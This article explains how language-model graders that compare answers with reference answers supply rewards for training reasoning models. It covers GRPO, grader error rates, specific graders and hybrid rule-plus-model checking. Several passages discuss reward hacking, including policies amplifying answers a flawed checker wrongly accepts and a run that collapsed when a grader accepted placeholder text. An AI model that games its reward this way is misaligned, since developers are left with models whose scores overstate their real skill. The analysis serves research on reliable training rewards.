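# LLM answer graders as training rewards for reasoning models: accuracy gains and resistance to gaming

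## How checking an answer becomes a training reward

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. Developers improve such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the *policy*, attempts many problems and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. If every problem has a known correct answer, called the *reference answer*, the reward can come from checking the attempt against it instead of from a person's opinion. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

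A short program called a *rule-based checker* can compare the policy's answer with the reference using fixed string, numeric or symbolic rules. This works well when the reference is a number such as "42" but badly when it is a sentence about contract law. Researchers have therefore turned to a second language model to judge whether the answer matches the reference. Papers call this model a verifier, a judge or a generative reward model; *grader* is the plainest term. A grader's usefulness as a reward source depends on how often its verdicts are right and whether they stay right after a policy has trained against them for thousands of steps.

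### One training step

A training question might be "How long does a train at 80 km/h need to cover 240 km?", with the reference answer "3 hours". The policy writes several independent answers, each with its own reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or 512 answers, over 10,400 steps. The policy puts the final result of each answer in an agreed place, such as a box, where a program can find it. The checker compares only that result, not the reasoning, with the reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

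An algorithm must then turn these ones and zeros into a change in the model. A common choice is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward an answer should expect. GRPO drops that second model and uses the other answers to the same question as the yardstick. If a group of $G$ answers receives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of answer $i$ is

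$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ the standard deviation of its rewards. The advantage is thus the distance of an answer's reward above or below the average, in standard deviations.

Suppose the policy generates eight answers and the checker accepts one. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.354, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.5, and each of the other seven gets about −0.35. If the checker instead accepts six of the eight, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.463, so each accepted answer gets about 0.54 and each rejected one about −1.62. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven; dividing by eight gives accepted answers advantages of 2.65 and 0.58.) An accepted answer therefore changes the policy much more when few others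 are accepted. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Once an answer's probability has moved beyond a set range around its old value in the direction the advantage favors, moving it further does not improve the training objective. A separate penalty grows as the policy drifts from an earlier copy of itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that practitioners often sample many more answers per question than they would with other algorithms, because each advantage depends on comparing answers within the group.

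Nothing in the formula refers to truth. The only thing that enters it is the checker's verdict.

### When the verdict is wrong

Checkers sometimes reject correct answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as an example of equivalent answers that are hard to match with hand-written rules. A crude checker for the train question might compare the first numeral in the answer with 3 and ignore the units. The table shows this checker's verdicts on eight invented answers, the advantages GRPO would assign based on those verdicts, and the advantages it would assign with a perfect checker.

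| Final answer | In truth | Verdict | Kind of error | Advantage given | Advantage deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | correct | accept | none | +0.94 | +0.72 |
| 3 h | correct | accept | none | +0.94 | +0.72 |
| 3.0 hours | correct | accept | none | +0.94 | +0.72 |
| 180 minutes | correct | reject | false negative | −0.94 | +0.72 |
| three hours | correct | reject | false negative | −0.94 | +0.72 |
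| 3 minutes | wrong | accept | false positive | +0.94 | −1.21 |
| 4 hours | wrong | reject | none | −0.94 | −1.21 |
| 0.33 hours | wrong | reject | none | −0.94 | −1.21 |

A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct answer that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, which is one in three in the table. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, which is two in five. *Recall* is one minus the false negative rate, or 60%. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is three in four, or 75%.

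A checker's precision depends on the policy as well as on the checker. Suppose a checker never rejects a correct answer and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If the policy gets 90% of its answers right, more than 99% of the accepted answers are correct. If it gets 5% right, only about half are. High precision measured on a strong model's answers is therefore weak evidence of how the same checker will behave on questions that the policy mostly fails. With that caveat, Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers had precision above 99% and average recall of 86% on mathematics, so almost all the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected about one correct answer in seven.

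The designer also has to choose what counts as correct. A reference answer can be wrong, and a policy can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, point out that the second case is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not an error if the designer wanted the right final answer. Most work on RLVR uses the final answer as the standard.

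The two errors affect training differently. In the table, the correct answer "180 minutes" becomes less likely when it should become more likely. The policy loses some correct behaviour along with the phrasing, though it can often recover by learning to write its results in a form the checker accepts. This is harder for some correct answers. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows a physics problem with the reference "4.9 J", where a rule-based checker rejected the equivalent "4.9 N·m". If the rejected answer was the only correct one in its group, all rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from having solved the problem.

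A false positive makes the policy more likely to produce the same type of wrong answer, which the checker accepts again, so the next update reinforces it further. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives. The false positive's advantage is largest, 2.5 in a group of eight, when every honest attempt has failed, so hard questions are especially important to the problem of gaming. How far the loop runs depends on whether the policy can reproduce what triggered the acceptance. It can if the checker ignores units, for example, but not if the checker accepts wrong answers at random.

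### Three kinds of reward model

Language models supplied rewards well before RLVR, and the older arrangements differ from grading in what the reward model gets to see.

A *preference model* learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, and it returns a score for overall quality. People traditionally judged the pairs, though a language model now often does this. DeepSeek built 66,000 such pairs for helpfulness by having one of its own models compare the two responses four times, in random order, and keeping only the pairs with a clear verdict. The preference model has no correct answer to check a response against, so whatever raters tend to like, including length or a confident tone, can raise the score, and a policy can learn to produce it.

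A *reference-free verifier* judges whether a solution is correct from the question and the solution alone. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* was trained on labels from rule checks of final answers, but it scored new solutions without a reference. Some reference-free verifiers score every reasoning step. Verifying without a reference is hard because reliably spotting the flaw in a solution takes much of the skill needed to solve the problem.

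In RLVR, a grader gets the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and decides only whether the two answers agree. It doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that judging with a reference is typically easier than judging without one, which they say is as hard as finding the first mistake in a response. Their evidence is that quite different language models reached nearly the same verdicts across many subjects when given a reference written by an expert.

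That evidence is good but indirect, because two models can agree when both are right or when both make the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models together provide only about two independent votes. Comparing answers can also be difficult. Among the answers that rules had rejected, Huang and colleagues found some where a grader had to do real algebra to show that two expressions were equal. Still, a reference seems to remove most of the difficulty of judging, and with it most of the need for the grader to be as capable as the policy.

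### Why the reward looked hard to game

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy raises its training reward without getting better at the intended task. Preference models were known to be vulnerable to it. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

Checking against a reference answer appeared to prevent this kind of gaming. The rules check only the final answer, so charm, length and confidence cannot help. The standard of correctness is fixed in advance, and the policy cannot change it. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) give the most confident version of this view in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*: "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker." Gupta and Joshi note that the work on PRIME, a method for rewarding individual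 reasoning steps, also described exact matching as unhackable.

These arguments are about deterministic programs, and they are too strong even there, as the train checker's failure to check units shows. They apply only partly to a language-model grader. The reference still determines the right answer, but the grader is a neural network whose input includes text that the policy wrote, so its verdict can depend on features of that text unrelated to whether the answers match. DeepSeek declined to use any neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are susceptible to hacking in large-scale training. It also warned that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on.

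### From rules to trained graders

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), in which the Allen Institute for AI took the usual set-up for learning from human preferences and replaced the preference model with a function that checks the answer. A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned none. The Institute used the PPO algorithm to train on roughly 30,000 prompts from school and competition mathematics and from instructions with checkable constraints. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. In a side experiment, adding a preference model's scores to the check gave worse results on GSM8K than the check alone.

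DeepSeek made the method famous two months later. Its model R1-Zero learned from rule-based rewards without first imitating worked solutions, and its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Relying on rules limited the training data. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the science questions were all multiple choice, and the mathematics set left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. DeepSeek did use a grader at one stage, when it collected solutions for a later round of supervised training. It gave another of its models the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and asked for an analysis followed by a verdict of correct or incorrect. A wrong verdict at that stage lets a bad example into the dataset, but the verdicts are not used as rewards to update a model at each training step.

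In the same month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI took the other approach. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two mathematics graders, each on about 800,000 examples, to judge a response given the question and the reference answer. The grader that returned a single number was 84.4% accurate, while the one that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict reached 98.5%. Later work has the same division between a *discriminative* grader, which is trained to output only the verdict, and a *generative* grader, which reasons in writing first. Papers don't always use the terms this way. Su and colleagues, for example, call their grader generative although it outputs only a 0 or a 1, which makes it discriminative in this sense.

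Kimi's figures favour written reasoning by a wide margin, but they measure accuracy on fixed sets of answers, outside the training loop. They don't show how accurate either version stays when a policy is adapting to it, and they cover only mathematics. Su and colleagues, at Tencent, objected that 800,000 examples was a lot of data for a grader limited to one subject. Within a few months, they and Ma and colleagues had each trained a grader intended for many subjects, using much less data. Ma and colleagues named theirs General-Verifier.

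## The case for one grader across all subjects

A *general grader* is meant to work in any subject and on any form of answer. One argument for it is that rules cannot handle some answers. Ma and colleagues object that hand-written rules require a fixed form, miss answers that differ in wording or units, and need new work for every discipline. In *VerifyBench*, a benchmark for graders, Li, Li and colleagues note that reasoning models' responses are often long, varied and nuanced, which makes matching harder. If one small model could compare answers in law, medicine and physics, any exam question with a known answer could be used for training.

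Su and colleagues measured how much of that material rule-based grading excludes, using two collections of Chinese exam questions translated into English. One had 773,000 school mathematics problems, and the other had 638,000 college-level questions from at least 48 subjects. Only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the multi-subject questions had a single number as the answer, which a rule can easily check. Many of the other mathematics references had several parts or included explanation. They averaged 34 words at elementary level and 54 at high-school level, compared with about one word in GSM8K and in MATH, a standard set of competition problems.

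The count somewhat understates what rules can check. Symbolic rules can also check many algebraic expressions, and the multi-subject questions were originally multiple choice, so a program could have checked the letter before Su and colleagues removed the options. Removing them is reasonable because a policy that picks at random among four letters earns a reward a quarter of the time. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance's report on its reasoning model, describes the same conversion as a way to eliminate guessing. Without the options, the answer to a law question is a phrase, and the policy may word it differently from the reference answer.

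Training a separate grader for each subject would take a lot of data. *Kimi k1.5* used about 800,000 examples for each of its mathematics graders, and repeating that for 48 subjects would take about 38 million. Rule-based grading requires someone to standardise the reference answers and make the policy write in a format that a program can parse. Su and colleagues impose no format on the reference answers or the policy's responses. Training only on mathematics can also weaken a model in other subjects. Ma and colleagues point to s1, a model whose mathematics training raised its mathematics scores but lowered its results by 4–6% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

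The argument also requires that comparing answers be easy enough for a small model. As evidence, Su and colleagues cite the agreement between verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, exceeded 0.86 on mathematics and 0.88 on the multi-subject questions, so the verdicts were no less consistent outside mathematics. Taking the majority of several verdicts from the Qwen model made little difference.

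A policy trained with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model as its grader scored 58.8% on mathematics, compared with 62.7% when the grader was the 72-billion-parameter model. Both teams therefore trained a small model specifically to grade, using a larger model as its teacher.

### General-Verifier

Ma and colleagues began with WebInstruct, a collection of about 5 million items from websites such as StackExchange and educational portals. They traced the items to their original pages and dropped questions without a clearly identifiable human-written answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then selected the questions with short, checkable answers, which left about 1 million. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each question by subject, answer type and difficulty. Because most of the questions were about mathematics, the team removed those below university level in that subject.

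Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote eight solutions to each remaining question. The team discarded questions it failed all eight times, which were probably garbled or unanswerable, and questions it solved all eight times, which were too easy. They published the final set of about 230,000 questions as WebInstruct-verified.

This filter should catch many wrong reference answers, because eight genuine attempts at a question will rarely match a wrong answer. But it also removes questions that are too hard for Gemini, and questions that Gemini solved but marked as failures. The dataset therefore leans toward questions that Gemini can solve and grade.

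In three examples, a rule-based checker rejected a correct answer that General-Verifier accepted. One question gives the bowl-shaped surface $z = x^2 + y^2$ and asks for the line perpendicular to it at the point directly above $x = 4$, $y = 1$. The height there is 17 and the perpendicular direction is $(8, 2, -1)$, so the reference answer is $x = 4 + 8t$, $y = 1 + 2t$, $z = 17 - t$. The rejected answer gave the same three expressions without "x =", "y =" and "z =". A better rule could handle that omission. But $4 - 8t$, $1 - 2t$, $17 + t$ describes the same line, and comparing the expressions term by term would not show this. The checker has to take into account that the question asks for a line.

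Another question is to find the partial pressures of ethanol and 1-propanol above a mixture of the two. Each is the pure liquid's vapor pressure multiplied by its share of the mixture, which gives 0.300 × 100.0 = 30.0 torr for ethanol and 0.700 × 37.6 = 26.32 torr for 1-propanol. The reference is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr". The rejected answer was a full sentence that named both substances and gave the second pressure as 26.32 torr. To accept it, a checker must find the two numbers, match them to the right substances and allow for rounding. Allowing for rounding would be a mistake if the question required an exact value.

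The remaining case is the earlier physics problem about pushing a box against friction, where the reference is "4.9 J" and the answer is "4.9 N·m". Pushing the box takes a force of 0.5 × 1 kg × 9.8 m/s², or 4.9 newtons, over one metre. One joule is one newton-metre, so the answers are identical. The question matters here too, because engineers also use newton-metres for torque, which is not energy.

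Gemini could judge such cases itself, but Ma and colleagues considered it too expensive to consult on every answer in a large training run. They used its solutions, and its verdicts on them, to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The grader receives the question $q$, the reference answer $g$ and the short answer $s$ that a program has extracted from the policy's response. It then generates

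$$\hat{y} \sim P(y \mid q, g, s), \qquad \hat{y} = (y_{\text{cot}},\; y_{\text{label}})$$

where $y_{\text{cot}}$ is written reasoning and $y_{\text{label}}$ is a verdict of true or false. The verdict comes last, so it can draw on a unit conversion or a piece of algebra that the grader has just written out.

The verdict then becomes a reward. If the program finds no final answer to extract, the reward is −0.5. If the grader accepts the answer, the reward is

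$$r = 1 - 0.05 \times \min(10,\; |\ell_{\text{ref}} - \ell_{\text{ans}}|)$$

where $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ and $\ell_{\text{ans}}$ are the lengths of the reference and of the policy's answer. An accepted answer thus earns between 0.5 and 1. The sentence about partial pressures has 17 words to the reference's four, so by a count of words it would incur the full penalty and earn 0.5.

Ma and colleagues added the penalty to discourage excessively long output. It also affects questions that the policy always gets right. The rewards in such a group would otherwise all be equal and the policy would learn nothing from them, but the penalty makes the update favour answers about as long as the reference. Because the formula uses the absolute difference in length, an answer much shorter than the reference also loses reward.

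The team tested General-Verifier on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. It accepted 78.7% of them, while a rule-based checker accepted 22.2%. The rule-based checker did worst on lists and text strings. General-Verifier's advantage was especially large in physics and engineering, and smaller in economics, where more answers are multiple choice.

This is strong evidence that rules miss most correct answers in such a mixture of subjects. By comparison, the checkers that Huang and colleagues tested on mathematics alone had an average recall of 86%. The result is weaker evidence that General-Verifier is a good grader. It was trained on Gemini's verdicts, so agreement with Gemini is a favourable test, yet it still rejected about one in five of the answers that Gemini accepted. The sample also contained only answers that Gemini considered correct, so a grader that accepted everything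 would have scored 100%.

### The Tencent grader

Su and colleagues collected the training data for their grader while training a separate 7-billion-parameter policy. They trained the policy on 20,000 questions from each of their two collections, sampling four answers per question. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged every answer, and its verdicts served as the policy's reward. The team then used all 160,000 answers and their verdicts to train the grader, another 7-billion-parameter model, to give the same verdicts. They left the 40,000 questions out of their later experiments, so the grader had not been trained on any question used there.

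Su and colleagues collected data during training to expose the grader to realistic mistakes. A policy's answers change as it improves, and some are badly formatted, which they expected to make the grader more robust. General-Verifier was instead trained on solutions from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a stronger model than the policies whose answers General-Verifier would later grade. Collecting data during training probably makes the examples more like the answers the grader will later see. However, the policy that produced them was adapting to the 72-billion-parameter teacher, and a policy that adapts to the small grader may learn to write different answers.

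The Tencent grader sees the question, the reference and only the last non-empty line of the policy's response. Its instructions allow the reference to be in Chinese or another language. The grader must answer YES if the final answer matches the reference, and NO if it doesn't match or is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. The method avoids format rules because the policy doesn't have to box its answer and nothing has to be extracted. But if a response gives three sub-answers on three lines, the grader sees only the last one.

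The grader outputs a single token, without written reasoning. Su and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning has helped other graders but leave open how much is needed to decide whether two short answers in the same language mean the same thing.

### Soft rewards

A one-token verdict has a useful by-product. A language model assigns a probability to every token it could output, so the grader provides a measure of confidence along with its verdict. Su and colleagues use this to define a *soft reward*. If $c$ is the verdict, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and $\pi(1)$ and $\pi(0)$ are the probabilities of the two verdicts, the reward is

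$$r = \begin{cases} \pi(1) & \text{if } c = 1 \\ 1 - \pi(0) & \text{if } c = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first two cases are nearly the same. When the probabilities of the two verdicts sum to 1, $\pi(1)$ equals $1 - \pi(0)$, so the reward is the probability of "correct" whichever verdict the grader outputs.

Soft rewards are useful because many free-form answers are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Suppose the reference answer lists two causes of a disease, the policy's answer lists both plus a doubtful third, and the grader gives "correct" a probability of 0.6. If the grader samples its verdict from these probabilities, the same answer earns 1 about 60% of the time and 0 otherwise. The soft reward is always 0.6, which gives the same average without the randomness. If the grader instead always outputs the more likely verdict, the binary reward is always 1 and doesn't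 reflect the grader's uncertainty.

Su and colleagues compared soft and binary rewards using two graders, their own and its teacher, and three training algorithms. On mathematics, results with the two kinds of reward were within a point of each other, presumably because the graders were nearly certain of most verdicts. On the multi-subject questions, soft rewards did better in four of the six comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.9 points. Binary rewards did better in the other two, both with REINFORCE++, by 0.1 and 1.5 points. Soft rewards seem to help with varied answers, though not under every algorithm.

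Jaccard similarity, a soft rule-based score, worked much worse as a reward than a binary rule. It measures the share of words that the answer and the reference have in common. With one algorithm, training on it lowered the policy's mathematics score from 43.4% to 41.7%, while training on the binary rule raised it to 57.2%. Extra words lower the similarity even when the answer is right.

Soft rewards are rarely exactly equal, so it matters how the training algorithm normalises them. Suppose seven of eight wrong answers get a soft reward of 0.01 and the eighth gets 0.03. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group, which gives the eighth answer an advantage of about 2.5, as much as a single accepted answer would get among seven rejected ones. Su and colleagues normalise over a whole training batch instead, where a difference of 0.02 has little effect if rewards elsewhere in the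 batch vary widely. Soft rewards also don't correct the grader's confident mistakes. If the grader accepts a wrong answer with a probability of 0.99, the policy receives a reward of 0.99.

### Two designs, two teachers

In the terms introduced earlier, General-Verifier is a generative grader and the Tencent model a discriminative one. They also differ in other ways.

| | General-Verifier | Tencent grader |
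|---|---|---|
| Output | reasoning, then a verdict | one token |
| Part of the response it reads | extracted final answer | last non-empty line |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
| Teacher | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
| Answers in its training data | written by its teacher | written by a policy in training |
| Reward for an accepted answer | 1 minus a length penalty | 1, or a probability |

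General-Verifier's reasoning may compensate for its smaller size, but it has to generate that reasoning token by token for every answer, while the Tencent grader needs only one generation step. Extracting the final answer keeps most of the policy's text out of General-Verifier's input, but a correct solution gets a −0.5 reward if the program can't find its final answer.

Both graders were trained on verdicts from teacher models, not people, and they inherit their teachers' errors. Over many thousands of examples, a teacher's random errors tend to cancel out, but the student model learns the consistent ones, such as accepting answers that are rounded too much. The agreement between Qwen and GPT-4o can't rule out a consistent error that both models share. General-Verifier's teacher also judged solutions it had written itself, so one misunderstanding could produce both a wrong solution and a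 verdict that the solution was correct.

Such errors can ruin a training run. In early experiments in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a grader failed to reject meaningless placeholder text, and the model being trained collapsed before completing one pass through the data.

### Graders in laboratories' training runs

Several Chinese companies have used reference-based graders to train much larger models. ByteDance used one on 100,000 problems, mostly mathematics with some physics and chemistry. *Seed1.5-Thinking* describes two versions of the grader. Seed-Verifier follows principles written by people and returns YES or NO. Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons before giving its verdict. ByteDance trained it by reinforcement learning alongside ordinary mathematics problems, treating each verdict as an answer to check.

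On their training examples, Seed-Verifier was more than 98% accurate and Seed-Thinking-Verifier more than 99%. On 456 human-labelled examples, Seed-Verifier fell to 82.7%, while Seed-Thinking-Verifier reached 99.3%. ByteDance chose those examples from cases that Seed-Verifier could not handle reliably, so the gap is much wider than it would be on typical answers. For example, when given $2^{19}$ and 524288, which are equal, Seed-Verifier might return YES on one occasion and NO on another. ByteDance also states that written reasoning makes the grader harder to hack, but reports no measurement of this. It concedes that the reasoning uses significant GPU time.

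*Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), from the delivery company Meituan, reports a more informative comparison because it includes rules. On a test set labelled by people, rules were 80.9% accurate, a grader that output only true or false was 94.0% accurate, and a grader that reasoned first was 98.8% accurate. In a training step with 512 answers, like DeepSeek's, those rates would mean about 98, 31 and 6 wrong verdicts. Most of the improvement came from replacing rules with a model, but reasoning then removed four-fifths of the remaining errors. This partly answers the question Su and colleagues left open, at least for science and mathematics. Meituan chose the reasoning grader for all its problems in those fields.

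Other developers report similar choices. *Adaptive Deep Reasoning* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter grader that compares a response with the standard answer step by step, accounting for the question type and any sub-questions. Its developers found it more accurate than rules on complex formulas. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also uses model graders for science and mathematics, after an internal trial in which they outperformed a rule-based checker by 2.0% on average.

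Some graders use a reference answer to judge the quality of the policy's answer rather than to check whether the two match. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), on the model CompassMax-V3-Thinking, describes one that gives a reward of 1 if a response is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse. This grader was trained on preference data and judges quality, so it is closer to a preference model than to General-Verifier.

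Less is public about American laboratories. In August 2025 the technology news outlet The Information published an article titled "Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon". A press report is weaker evidence than a laboratory's own account, and a verifier for many subjects does not have to use reference answers.

The companies' reports provide better support for model graders in science and mathematics than for one grader across all subjects. ByteDance, Meituan and StepFun all use programs to check code, and ByteDance and StepFun also use them to check logic puzzles. To simplify grading, ByteDance rewrote some mathematics problems to have integer answers, and Meituan excluded questions with several parts. Neither company reports its grader's accuracy on law, history or medicine, where the argument from flexibility matters most.

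*MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a narrower role for the grader. MiniMax checked nearly 50,000 mathematics problems by rule, and kept only problems whose reference answers the checker could parse. It used a grader for scientific and factual questions whose answers have several valid forms. These questions were part of a general set of 25,000 samples, some of which had no correct answer. Rules or test programs could check more than 130,000 other problems in mathematics, logic and programming.

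This grader rates how well an answer matches the reference on a five-grade scale, another way of giving partial credit. MiniMax tested it on examples labelled by people, especially ones that rules had graded incorrectly. It also had the grader choose the best of several responses to a question, and compared how often the chosen response was correct with how often at least one response was. The difference shows how often the grader fails to choose a correct response when one is available. MiniMax began training with only the tasks that rules could check, then gradually added the others.

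## The case for rules first and a model second

MiniMax chose either a program or a grader to check the answers to each problem. With a *hybrid grader*, the choice depends on the individual answer. A rule-based checker first examines every answer, and those it accepts earn the reward. A language model then examines only the rejected answers and can reverse the rejection.

Rules come first because the two kinds of checker tend to err in opposite directions. When a rule matches an answer to the reference, it is almost never wrong, so running a model as well takes time and risks a mistake. When a rule finds no match, the answer may be wrong or just in an unexpected form, and a model can often distinguish the two. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Cai and colleagues on 500 MATH problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model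 rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

### How often rules err

The most detailed figures come from Huang and colleagues. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, collected 8,000 answers from several models, and had GPT-4o label each answer as matching the reference or not. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 answers (kappa 0.93). They then ran three widely used checkers on the answers from one of the models, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and repeated the test on WebInstruct-verified, Ma and colleagues' multi-subject collection. The table shows each checker's recall.

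| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average, mathematics | WebInstruct-verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

Precision was at least 99% on mathematics and 98% on the multi-subject questions. The average recall of 86% quoted earlier is for the Verl checker, which mostly compares strings. The other two checkers can parse formulas and missed only about half as many correct answers. Better programming therefore solves part of the problem without any model. But even the better checkers rejected about one in eight correct answers on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four sets for them, and about half of the correct answers outside mathematics.

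Some of these rejections would be hard to prevent with rules. One question asks for the number of points where the diagonals of an $n$-sided polygon intersect. The reference answer was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four corners, and the rejected answer was the same quantity written as $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. In another, the reference answer was $\pi/4$ and the rejected answer was 45°, which are equal only because the question asks for an angle.

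Recall also falls as models improve. The Hugging Face checker averaged 92% recall on answers from two models that reason at length, and did better on answers from two models that write short solutions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving harder questions, whose answers are harder to match. A model in training may offset some of the drop by adapting its format, but a test on fixed answers can't measure that.

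Because precision depends on the policy, the false positive rate is the better measure. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports it for 750 answers to 250 mathematics problems, hand-picked because their answers are hard to check. Three rule-based checkers accepted between 0% and 1.6% of the wrong answers, while General-Verifier accepted 6.3%.

Rules can still make systematic errors. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, a sensible margin for decimals. For any whole-number reference of 10,000 or more, this checker accepted every answer that was off by one. For example, it would accept 12,377 for a counting problem whose answer is 12,376. The other three checkers in the test accepted no off-by-one answers at any size. A hybrid grader never rechecks answers that its rules accept, so it would reward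 these errors too.

### Why rules reject correct answers

Xin also measured false negatives without relying on anyone's judgement. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction in unreduced form, and tested whether the checker still accepted them. Any rejection is therefore a mistake. Starting from 4,990 reference answers, Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations, scoring each only on the kinds of rewriting it is designed to handle. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

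Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures of Math-Verify's default configuration. For example, it accepted ½ written in LaTeX, the typesetting code models use for formulas, but rejected the same LaTeX followed by a full stop. A few lines of code could fix such failures with less compute than a grader would need. The range is not a range of false negative rates in training, because about half of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation, and real policies don't produce every variant equally often.

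*TinyV* (2025) examines 226,000 model-written answers that a checker called Prime Verifier had rejected. The questions came from Big-Math, a large mathematics dataset. Language models judged 38.5% of the rejected answers to be correct. Common causes of these mistaken rejections included a list in a different order, an interval written as an inequality, and an exact value where the reference was rounded, such as 84/13 days for 6.46.

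This figure is the share of rejected answers that were correct, not the false negative rate, so it depends on how often the policy answers correctly. A checker with 86% recall and no false positives would produce it if the models got about 82% of their answers right. If they got 20% right, only about 3% of the answers the same checker rejected would be correct.

The labels may also be somewhat generous. The audit's examples of wrongly rejected answers include 1.3% for a reference of 1.27%, which is correct only if the question allows that much rounding. In another example, the reference lists ten numbers and the answer omits one of them, the number 10. Unless that omission is a misprint, the rule was right to reject the answer.

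### What a second stage adds

If the rules have recall $R_{\text{rule}}$ and false positive rate $F_{\text{rule}}$, and the model has rates $R_{\text{model}}$ and $F_{\text{model}}$ on the answers that the rules reject, the hybrid's rates are

$$R = R_{\text{rule}} + (1 - R_{\text{rule}})\,R_{\text{model}}, \qquad F = F_{\text{rule}} + (1 - F_{\text{rule}})\,F_{\text{model}}$$

Suppose the rules accept 86% of correct answers and the model accepts 62% of the remaining 14%. The model then recovers 8.7% of all correct answers. This reduces the share that goes unrewarded from 14% to about 5%, even though the model rejects more than a third of the correct answers it checks.

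The 62% is the recall of a 1.5-billion-parameter grader that Huang and colleagues trained, measured on answers that the Hugging Face checker had rejected. That checker's recall is 93%, so the formula gives about 97% for the hybrid, whose measured recall was 96.8%.

For their main training experiment they used an ordinary reasoning model of the same size, not trained to grade. The table compares it with General-Verifier, with each used alone and after the Hugging Face rules. The figures are averages over the four mathematics sets.

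| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| Untrained 1.5B model alone | 97.5% | 76.1% |
| Rules, then untrained 1.5B model | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| General-Verifier alone | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Rules, then General-Verifier | 99.1% | 98.8% |

Rules help most when the model behind them is weak. The untrained model is a poor grader on its own, partly because it overthinks simple cases, and it rejects nearly a quarter of correct answers. Running it after the rules raises their recall by about 3 points but lowers precision to 98%, which means the share of accepted answers that are wrong quadruples from 0.5% to 2.0%. With General-Verifier, the rules add less than 2 points of recall and leave precision unchanged.

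### A small model for rejected answers

The model described in *TinyV* is built only for the second stage and runs only when Prime Verifier has rejected an answer. It is a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's boxed answer, and outputs "True" or "False".

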